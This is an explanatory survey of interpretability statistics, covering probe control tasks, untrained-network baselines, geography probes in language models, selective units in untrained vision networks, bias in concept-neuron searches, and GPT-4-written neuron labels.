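Recent papers use both control tasks and description length, though control tasks seem to be more common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied them to 25 language models. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. For the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", it was near zero, although linear probes had accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers. A word's spelling almost determines its base form, so the real task, like the control task, is mostly memorizing words. Low selectivity is therefore expected and doesn't show that the information is missing.

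Control tasks can still expose false findings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes on six models to predict the color of an object. The correct color was among the probe's top ten predictions at least 82 percent of the time, but control probes did as well or better. There were only about eight colors, so a probe could succeed by learning which answers were common.

Comparison with random labels suits some tasks poorly. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used it for parts of speech in six languages but not for the topics of news articles, because a random tag for each word does not apply to a whole text. They compared the topic probes with an untrained network. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied how models count the letters in a word and prevented memorization by testing only on words absent from the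 training data.

When a probe is tested only on new sequences, subtracting the control task's score can raise the result instead of lowering it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some probes predicted the frequency statistics of short word sequences, and all the test sequences were new. The control probes did worse than always guessing the average, so their scores were negative. Subtracting these scores made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

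Other researchers design their random labels to account for patterns a probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

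*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question a random answer and calls this a control task. But if each question occurs only once, the probe cannot reuse a memorized answer on the test questions. Accuracy on the random answers should then be close to chance, as with ordinary shuffled labels, so the comparison can't detect the kind of memorization that concerned Hewitt and Liang.

Description length is still used for narrower questions. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to study features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with shuffled labels and with a classifier given only the surface text. The second comparison closely resembles the baseline that Pimentel and colleagues favored, which measures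 how much one could predict without the network's use of context.

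## Probes for sentiment, grammar and geography compared with untrained networks

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorize, but not whether the network gained the information the probe reads through training. To test that, researchers use the real labels to train the same kind of probe on activations from networks with the same design but random weights. The scores from these networks form an untrained-network null, which researchers compare with the trained network's score.

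*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three well-known kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

### Three experiments

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative sentences. For grammar, they trained probes on BERT to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences.

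The geography task repeats an experiment from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), in which a linear probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations on the place's name. The researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average has a negative R².

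| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | every layer is better | no layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech | every layer is better | only the middle layers are better |
| Place coordinates | R² is already about 0.45 before the first layer | clearly better by the final layers |

The sentiment result may look contradictory because the two comparisons use different standards. Suppose the probe on trained BERT gets 70 percent of the 1,000 sentences right, while the probes on random networks average 66 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points.

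1. Guessing would get 50 percent right, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The trained network is 20 points above that, or more than 12 standard deviations.
2. It is only 4 points above the average random network. Dividing by 3 gives an effect size, or Z score, of 1.3.
3. About 9 of the 100 random networks would score at least 70 percent, so p is (1 + 9)/(100 + 1), or 0.10.

In the geography task, the Z score relative to random networks was about 25 by the final layers, although the paper describes the trained layers' advantage as slight. Z is the gap between the trained network's R² and the random networks' mean R², divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' R² values, so a small gap can produce a large Z. If that standard deviation were 0.004, a gap of 0.10 would give a Z of 25. The p-value cannot reflect a Z this large, because with 100 random networks it is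 never below 1/101.

A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers also requires at least 239 random networks, so 100 are too few. One hundred can be enough if researchers instead keep only the best layer's score from each random network.

### Why random networks score well

A language model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table. In a fully random BERT these vectors are meaningless, but a token gets the same vector every time it occurs. Each vector has 768 entries, and two random vectors of that size are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√768, or about 0.04. A probe can therefore tell most words apart.

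That is enough to predict sentiment. A linear probe multiplies the average of the word vectors by a set of weights w, and

w · (average of the vectors) = average of (w · each vector)

so the probe in effect gives every word a score and averages the scores. It can learn a low score for "awful" and a high one for "excellent" without any help from the network. Random layers mix the vectors but don't erase them, because each layer adds its output to its input. The same applies to parts of speech, since most words usually have the same tag.

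In the geography task, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomized only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and passing the embeddings through the random layers lowered it only to about 0.38. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how word vectors come to contain geographic information. How often two place names occur together in text depends mostly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that, in simple word embedding models, this pattern arranges the vectors so that a linear probe can recover the places' coordinates, and it finds similar arrangements in large language models.

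In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) looked for words whose vectors are similar to those of place names in a particular region, such as the east. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "centred", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue. None of these words states a longitude, but for some words, similarity to a place's name correlated with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

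Some place names also indicate where the place is. About a quarter of the place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark used only the activations at the last token, so they changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing on the state's name. The Pythia experiment averaged activations over all the tokens in a name, so its probes could use "Iowa" directly.

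### What to randomize

Randomizing different parts of a network answers different questions.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | the network's design and the identity of each token | Did training make the concept easier to read? |
| All weights except the embeddings | what training stored about each token | Do the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
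| The weights of one layer | all the other trained layers | Does this layer contribute? |
| The order of the trained weights in each layer | the sizes of the weights | Does their arrangement matter? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | everything learned up to then | Did later training add anything? |
| The directions of the activations, by a random rotation | all distances between activations | Are single neurons special? |

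An R² of 0.45 from trained embeddings is evidence that Pythia learned something about geography. Comparing the trained network with a null that keeps those embeddings leaves out this learning, because the comparison measures only what the later layers add. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, the null scores would probably have been lower and the trained network's advantage larger.

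Some of these changes suit only certain claims. Rotating the activations does not change a linear probe's score, because the probe's weights can rotate with them. Rotation is therefore useless as a null for these probes, but it is useful for a claim about a single neuron, since it replaces each neuron with an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Randomizing a single layer gives the trained layers after it inputs unlike any they had in training, so a lower score further on may reflect that disruption as much as the loss of what the randomized layer had computed.

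None of these methods requires retraining the network. *The Dead Salmons* recommends stating which null a study used and notes that several take no more computation than running the inputs through the network once.

### When a trained network fails to beat the null

BERT still contains information about sentiment despite this result, since probes can read it from every layer. A trained network can use information that would be just as easy to read without training. For example, BERT might rely heavily on the word "awful" even if training did nothing to make "awful" easier to identify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise says that the layers that failed the test still contain information about parts of speech, and that the quantity of interest is how much the trained network adds compared with an untrained one.

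The untrained-network null is therefore mainly relevant to one meaning of "encodes", that training put the concept there. Researchers don't need this null if they only want to know whether a probe can read the concept. They often present a probe's accuracy as evidence of what a model has learned, but accuracy that untrained networks can match doesn't show that.

The sentiment result doesn't rule out an effect of training. The effect sizes rose in BERT's later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference between those layers and the random networks. The test may also have missed a difference in how the networks store sentiment. In a fully random network, the vector for "superb" is unrelated to the vector for "excellent", so a probe that wasn't trained on "superb" has no basis for classifying it as positive. Training may place the two vectors close together. If the test sentences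 contained only opinion words that were absent from the probe's training data, accuracy on the random networks should fall to about chance, while accuracy on the trained network might not.

### Maps of the world in larger models

Gurnee and Tegmark got their original results mainly from Llama-2, a family of much larger models. Their datasets covered 39,585 places around the world, places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's R² was 0.91 for the coordinates of world places it had not been trained on. It was 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

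A nonlinear probe raised the world score only to 0.93, so the information was almost entirely linear. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Probes also worked fairly well on kinds of places missing from their training data.

The hardest alternative to rule out, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves, was that the model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn each country's coordinates from its training data. To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place tested, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right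 direction relative to other places, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might also have features for regions larger than a country.

Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". One of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments partly addresses this. They fixed the activity of a single "time neuron" in a smaller Llama-2 model at different values, which changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They also set two "space neurons" to zero and listed the contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most, such as climate types and the word "Europe". These lists show where the neurons matter, but not how much they matter on average.

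None of these checks compared the probes with untrained networks or with the embeddings. Barenholtz made the comparison with embeddings on the same data, using two kinds of word vectors that don't change with context. GloVe has one vector per word, so Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Wikipedia2Vec also has one vector per Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have separate vectors. The table gives results for 5,984 new places. The last column is the correlation between true and predicted positions within the same country.

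| Source of the probe's input | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Barenholtz emphasizes that the vectors for whole places match Pythia-2.8B. They match it in R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two sets of predictions can have the same R² even if one is usually much more accurate. The place vectors also have an advantage because the right place is already identified for each one, whereas a language model must work out which place a name refers to.

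The layers of Llama-2-7B add information to its input embeddings, which gave an R² of only 0.53 and 0.60 when averaged over the name. This is mostly information about which country a place is in. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. A high R² on this dataset is therefore poor evidence of a detailed map.

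But there is some evidence that the model stores more about a place's location than its country. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its R² was close to zero, as expected. Within countries, however, its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with true longitude, higher than before the removal. Some of this information was also in GloVe word vectors. Removing that part too reduced the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so the model holds some information about position within countries that GloVe lacks.

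No probe did well on continents left out of its training data. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Leaving out a continent is a harsher test than leaving out a country because the probe must extrapolate to a whole region of the map. The probe could fail even if the model has a consistent internal map, because it may have learned to convert that map into coordinates only for the continents it was trained on.

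### Several explanations that fit equally well

A list of countries and a map of the world can both explain an accurate geography probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and considers it the most fundamental of four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error includes random variation between datasets or training runs, and failing to correct for multiple tests.
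- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a linear probe can't capture a nonlinear relation.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, researchers report that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

Comparisons with untrained networks address much of the mismatch, but neither they nor better statistics can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions.

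The paper gives an example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so its output always equals X. A researcher who removes B finds that A alone produces the right output, and might conclude that A is responsible for it. Removing A instead would support the same conclusion about B. Because A and B are interchangeable, neither more data of this kind nor a preference for simple explanations can determine which conclusion is right.

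A different experiment can separate the explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network's output becomes 1, whereas it would stay at 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the explanation that both matter. In the geography task, leaving a country out of the probe's training data plays a similar role, because a list of countries and a map lead to different predictions for a country the probe has never seen. In large networks, researchers usually don't know in advance which experiment will separate the explanations.

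### Number and face units in untrained vision networks

Vision researchers had already found selective units in untrained networks, and some treated the units as a discovery about the brain. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and looked for units that respond more to faces than to other objects. The last of its convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, had an average of 250 such units among 43,264. The threshold was p < 0.001, without correction for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce at most about 43.

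These units also responded more strongly to new sets of faces that weren't used to select them, so selection bias doesn't explain them either. They responded less to faces with scrambled parts. Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections could be enough to give newborn animals a basic sensitivity to faces. The finding also means that a face-selective unit in a trained network is not, by itself, evidence that the network learned about faces.

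The evidence for number-selective units is more disputed. Nasr and colleagues had reported that 9.6 percent of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network were selective for the number of dots in an image. Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, 2020) found such units even after randomly rearranging the trained weights within each layer. Zhang and Wu (*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*) applied Nasr and colleagues' test to an untrained network and classified 12.8 percent of its units as number-selective, a larger share than in the trained network.

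Zhang and Wu blamed the small number of test images. The original study had used seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three dot styles. When they used 20 images per combination, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it fell to zero. They concluded that the network had no sense of number.

Small samples were a problem, probably because they hid the effects of dot style rather than because the responses to number were pure noise. At the study's threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would make at most 1 percent of units appear selective. But the test also required that a unit show no significant effect of style and no significant interaction between style and number. With few images, many units pass because the test is too weak to detect these effects. More images reveal the effects and disqualify the units, even if they do respond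 to number. Units can still pass with plenty of data. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained specifically to recognize numbers, about 60 percent of units passed with 100 images per combination.

A count of selective units can also hide differences between trained and untrained networks. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* found number-selective units in both, but the untrained network's units tended to prefer the smallest or largest numbers, and their responses varied more. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger replaced the dots with photorealistic images with varied objects and backgrounds. The combined activity of units still encoded number in networks trained to recognize objects, but it did not distinguish the numbers in untrained networks.

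## Searching a network for the neuron that stands for a concept

To find the neuron for a concept, researchers usually score every neuron in a network and report the one with the highest score. Limited data make the scores too high on average, and picking the highest score favors neurons with large upward errors. The bias formula for spike trains roughly estimates the size of both effects.

### The best of 50,000 unrelated neurons

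Suppose 160 of 10,000 tokens are river names, and a researcher divides each neuron's activity into 16 bins that hold equal numbers of tokens. The label "river name or not" has an entropy of 0.118 bits, so no neuron can carry more information about it than that.

1. For a neuron unrelated to rivers, the formula gives an average score of (2 − 1)(16 − 1)/(2 × 10,000 × 0.693), or 0.0011 bits.
2. Multiplying a score by 2N ln 2, which is about 13,863 here, gives a number that approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 15 degrees of freedom. The highest of 50,000 independent draws from that distribution is typically about 50.
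3. The best of 50,000 unrelated neurons therefore scores about 50/13,863, or 0.0036 bits.

A real detector would stand out. A neuron active on 80 percent of the river names and 1 percent of the other tokens would carry 0.065 bits of information about whether a token is a river name, or 55 percent of that label's entropy.

But neighboring tokens resemble one another. If ten of them carry only as much information as one independent token, the effective sample is 1,000 tokens, 16 of them river names, and both chance scores grow tenfold.

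| Data | Average unrelated neuron | Best of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent tokens | 0.0011 bits (1% of the entropy) | 0.0036 bits (3%) |
| Ten neighboring tokens worth one | 0.011 bits (9%) | 0.036 bits (30%) |

In the second case, the best unrelated neuron looks, by chance, about as good as one that is active on half of the river names and 1 percent of the other tokens.

### When the formula is not enough

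The approximation is already rough in the second row, because 16 independent river names in 16 bins average only one per bin. The exact average score is about 0.0127 bits, not 0.0108. Many artificial neurons are also close to zero on most tokens, so all but one or two bins of equal width would be nearly empty. Neurons in the same network are correlated, so 50,000 of them give fewer independent chances of a high score by luck than the calculation assumes.

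A permutation test avoids these approximations. The researcher divides the text into excerpts of equal length, repeatedly shuffles them so that each excerpt's labels are paired with the activity from another excerpt, and records the highest score any neuron gets in each shuffle. This preserves the correlations between neurons and between neighboring tokens within an excerpt.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) takes this approach in a study of how a language model represents demographic identity. It searches 1,089 locations in the model for the best match with survey data, and compares that match's score with the highest score across all locations in each shuffle. It also chooses the location on part of the data and reports the score on the rest. A later experiment replaces activations to test whether the model uses the information. It has 12 pairs of inputs with 20 questions each. Because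 questions within a pair share a persona, the study calculates p-values from the 12 pairs instead of the 240 questions.

With enough data, the bias becomes negligible. To estimate how far ahead a language model plans, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) compressed blocks of its activations into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes shared. They used both the plug-in estimate, usually with the Panzeri–Treves correction, and an estimator that Paninski designed. The results were essentially identical, so the paper mostly reports the plug-in estimate.

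Their paper gives the bias the wrong sign and adds the correction instead of subtracting it, which would double the bias. The agreement with Paninski's method, which doesn't rely on this formula, suggests that the bias was too small for the mistake to matter. The amount of data needed to keep the bias that small depends on the number of codes. One of their analyses compares a variable with 1,024 codes to one with 64. The formula gives a bias there of about 0.05 bits with a million samples and 0.005 bits with ten million. Comparing a single neuron with 16 bins to a yes-or-no concept takes far less data.

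### Neuron rankings and sparse probes

A few years ago, researchers searching language models for concept neurons mostly relied on probes and controls instead of bias formulas. A common method was to train a probe, use it to rank the neurons by importance, and test the same probe's accuracy on only the top neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this method does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

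They ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT for grammatical properties such as tense and gender, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. As controls, they reversed each ranking, ordered the neurons at random, and gave each probe the rankings made by other methods. In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one probe was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than another probe was with its own best neurons.

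Memorization was part of the explanation. The probe that assumes each neuron's activity follows a bell curve was usually the more accurate of the two, but it had lower probe selectivity, the measure that Hewitt and Liang introduced. Its high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that it had found the right neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model used the top-ranked neurons. They shifted these neurons towards their average values for a different tense or gender and checked whether the model's output changed in that respect only. The simplest ranking, which orders neurons by the difference between their average values and needs no probe, was usually the most effective, although it usually had lower probing accuracy than the other two. Shifting 50 of its top neurons for Spanish gender made the model predict the right word in the wrong gender 37 percent of the time, while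 setting the same number of top-ranked neurons to zero never did. In layer 2, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons to zero without affecting the output.

Gurnee and colleagues designed their method, sparse probing, partly in response. A sparse probe can use only a few neurons, and when the limit is one, it becomes a search for the single best neuron. They chose neurons on training data and measured F1 on new data, for more than 100 concepts in seven models. The best neuron averaged about 0.83, and a random neuron 0.57. Both figures come from whichever layer did best in the test, so a little selection bias remains, but it can't explain the gap. With eight neurons, the chosen set averaged about 0.89 and a random set 0.76. The gap is smaller because even random neurons carry a good deal of information when combined.

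Another control compared the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. For two-word phrases such as "social security", the best 50 neurons in an early layer were better detectors than the best 50 mixtures. This supports treating single neurons in that layer as meaningful units, which a comparison with chance alone would not do.

Testing on new data did not correct for a narrow choice of examples. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that separated phrases like "social security" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. In a much wider range of text, the same neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The original test set contained almost none of these, so the high scores did not show that the neurons responded only to phrases like "social security".

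They found neurons that specialized more clearly in whole languages. Ablating one French neuron in Pythia 70M raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent, but ablating one in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2 percent. For facts about people, such as their occupation, ablating the best neurons had very little effect on the model's answers.

Recent studies still use random neurons as a baseline. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares each set of concept neurons with five random sets of the same size. Even if the concept neurons rank first of the six, the p-value is 1/6, so five sets are too few to test a single label by rank. The study instead tests each label with a method that assumes the random sets' scores are normally distributed. It finds 43 of 72 labels significant at the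 0.05 level, and 42 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A separate test combines the ranks across labels and doesn't make this assumption.

### Grandmother cells in a model for tables

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as a person's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used records of emergency department visits, and their concepts were the patients' diagnosis codes. TabPFN made four kinds of prediction, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours.

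Their two scores work as follows.

1. Compute the plug-in mutual information between every neuron and every diagnosis.
2. For a given neuron and diagnosis, find the share p of all neurons with at least as much information about that diagnosis.
3. The neuron's surprisal for the diagnosis is −ln p. TabPFN has 2,304 neurons, so the top neuron gets ln 2,304, or 7.74.
4. The neuron's selectivity for the diagnosis is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses.

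Because the scores depend only on ranks, any bias that affects all neurons equally cancels out. The ranks also discard the amount of information, so for every diagnosis one neuron gets a surprisal of 7.74, even if no neuron is related to that diagnosis.

Knauer and Rodner derive the null distribution from a formula instead of shuffling. If a neuron's ranks for different diagnoses are random and independent, the chance that its selectivity for one of C diagnoses is at least s is (1 − s)^(C − 1). With 20 diagnoses, a selectivity of at least 0.73 has a probability of 0.27¹⁹, or about 2 in 100 billion. They take the lower of the p-values for selectivity and surprisal and multiply it by 2NC to correct for N neurons, C diagnoses and two scores. The p-value for surprisal is at least 1/N, so its corrected value is at least 2C and can never be significant. As they acknowledge, the result depends entirely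 on selectivity.

For each task, they reported the neuron-diagnosis pair with the best combination of the two scores. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals.

| Prediction task | Diagnosis | Neuron's rank for it | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | congenital malformations | 5th of 2,304 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
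| Death in hospital | transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four neurons were significant, but neither was the most informative neuron for its diagnosis. The one neuron that ranked first had the lowest selectivity. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells.

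The most significant neuron was highly selective largely because it was so weakly related to the other diagnoses. Its surprisal for congenital malformations was 6.13 and its selectivity was 0.73, so its surprisals for all the other diagnoses add up to only about 2.3. They average roughly 0.1 each, whereas random ranks would average 1. The neuron must therefore have ranked near the bottom for almost every other diagnosis.

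A neuron whose activity hardly varies could have this profile. It would rank low for nearly every diagnosis, and a chance match with one rare diagnosis would make it look highly selective. The formula treats a neuron's rank for each diagnosis as independent of its other ranks, so it would greatly underestimate how often this happens. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption and scarce data among their limitations. The p-value of 0.000002 is therefore hard to interpret without a test that preserves the correlations among a neuron's ranks.

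### ConceptTracer's permutation test

Three months later, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, replaced the formula with a permutation test. They applied the same shuffle of patients' visits to every diagnosis, so diagnoses that often occur together still did so in the shuffled data. They left the neurons' activity unchanged, which preserved the correlations between neurons. They corrected for the search by comparing each real score with the highest score from the shuffled data.

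They also replaced surprisal with the mutual information itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined selectivity as one diagnosis's share of the neuron's total. They dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, which left 660 codes at three levels of detail. The earlier study listed 5,684 codes at the most detailed level alone.

Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly informative and selective. The newer version of TabPFN has 24 layers of 192 neurons, so that is at most 46 of 4,608 neurons. Common conditions such as depression, obesity and heart failure replaced congenital malformations and transport accidents among the best combinations of the two scores. The original findings may have depended on rare diagnoses, but the model, the scores and the list of diagnoses changed along with the test, so this comparison doesn't show why the results differ.

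Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts. Many of the 660 codes overlap. For example, depression has its own code but also falls under the code for mental disorders. A neuron that tracks depression splits its total between the two, so it scores lower than it would if the list contained only one of them. Knauer and colleagues point out that shorter lists tend to give higher values. Their significant pairs accordingly fell into two groups, with higher selectivity for the 24 broadest codes than for the detailed ones.

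The permutation test does not rule out that a neuron simply passes on part of the input. This is possible here because the patients' existing conditions were among TabPFN's inputs, and one of the best neurons, for disorders of fluid and salt balance, was in the first layer. A comparison with an untrained TabPFN would show whether training had made that neuron more selective.

### Searching for the concept instead

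Researchers can also start from a neuron and search a list of concepts for the best match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this resembles machine learning in reverse, since training starts from a human concept and searches for a network that fits it. Results about how well a trained network will do on new data therefore have counterparts for neuron labels.

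Their main result limits the error for every concept on the list at once. If a single score has a chance of at most δ/C of being wrong by more than some margin, then the chance that any of C scores is wrong by more than that margin is at most δ. This is the same reasoning as in the Bonferroni correction. For N independent inputs, a share ρ of which have the concept, the margin for AUROC is

margin = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) )

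With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence, ln(2C/δ) is ln 40,000, or 10.6. The margin is √(10.6/950), or about 0.11, for a concept on 5 percent of inputs, and √(10.6/20), or 0.73, for a concept on 0.1 percent of inputs. In the second case, a measured AUROC of 1 would guarantee only that the true value is at least 0.27, which is well below chance.

The size of the search matters much less than the rarity of the concept. For a single concept chosen in advance and present in 5 percent of inputs, the margin would be 0.06. Searching 1,000 concepts raises it to 0.11, and extending the guarantee to 50,000 neurons as well raises it only to 0.15. Reducing the margin for the rare concept to 0.11 would take about 475,000 inputs.

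Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case margins. If the neuron and the 1,000 concepts were all unrelated to one another, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.54 with each concept present in 5 percent of the 10,000 inputs. It would be nearly 0.8 with each present in only ten inputs. A permutation test would estimate this chance level directly, so it is more useful than the bound for deciding whether a particular label is better than chance.

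Accuracy can fail to distinguish a neuron that responds to a rare concept from an unrelated one, even though its margin is much narrower (only 0.023 in this example, however rare the concept) and it was the score that settled fastest as the data grew in simulations by Yan and colleagues. One of their simulated neurons is active on 90 percent of the inputs with a rare concept and on 5 percent of all inputs, which gives it an accuracy of 0.951. An unrelated neuron that is equally active would have an accuracy of 0.949, and the difference is far smaller than the margin.

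### Sets of candidate labels

The highest-scoring concept may also score only slightly higher than the others, in which case a different sample of inputs would produce a different label. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000, a common method labeled the same neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage".

They measure this instability with a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement.

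1. Draw as many images as the dataset contains, allowing repeats.
2. Find the best concept for the neuron on this sample.
3. Repeat 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

They applied this to neurons in three image-recognition networks, using two labeling methods. NetDissect compares a neuron's activity with image regions that people have labeled, while CLIP-Dissect uses a second network trained on images and captions. The table shows how often the most frequent label won on average, and how many labels it took to cover 90 percent of the runs.

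| Network | NetDissect: top label's share | NetDissect: labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: top label's share | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

Publishing one label per neuron would hide these differences. For ConvNeXt-Base, NetDissect chose its most frequent label in little more than a quarter of the runs, so most of its single labels would be nearly arbitrary choices among several candidates. Some of the competing labels may be near-synonyms, which would make the disagreement less serious than it appears.

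Yan and colleagues also prove a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is on the list and its true score exceeds all the others by a fixed amount. For AUROC in the example with 1,000 concepts on 5 percent of inputs, a single run is guaranteed to find the right concept 95 percent of the time only if that concept leads by at least 0.21. Closely related concepts such as "python" and "reptile" would rarely have scores that far apart.

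The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although all of them resample the same images. If those images favor the wrong concept, most of the runs will favor it too. A systematic flaw in the data has the same effect. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that appears to detect cloudy lungs but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If every image of cloudy lungs came from that hospital, the label "cloudy lungs" could win all 100 runs.

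## Written labels for neurons

A search through a list of concepts can only find concepts on the list. Researchers can avoid this limit by asking a language model to describe what activates a neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. They scored each label on how well it predicts when the neuron is active.

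### How a label gets its score

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the method as explaining, simulating and comparing.

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, and find the five that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activity at each token, and ask for a short description. This is the label.
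3. Give GPT-4 the label and ten excerpts without the activity values, and ask it to guess the neuron's activity at each token. Five of the excerpts contain tokens that strongly activate the neuron, and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. A perfect label scores 1, and a label unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

Most labels scored poorly. The average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary for a university course. Only about 1.5 percent of neurons scored above 0.72, and about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no simple description, GPT-4 may have failed to find one that exists,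 or GPT-4 may have predicted the neuron's activity badly from a good label.

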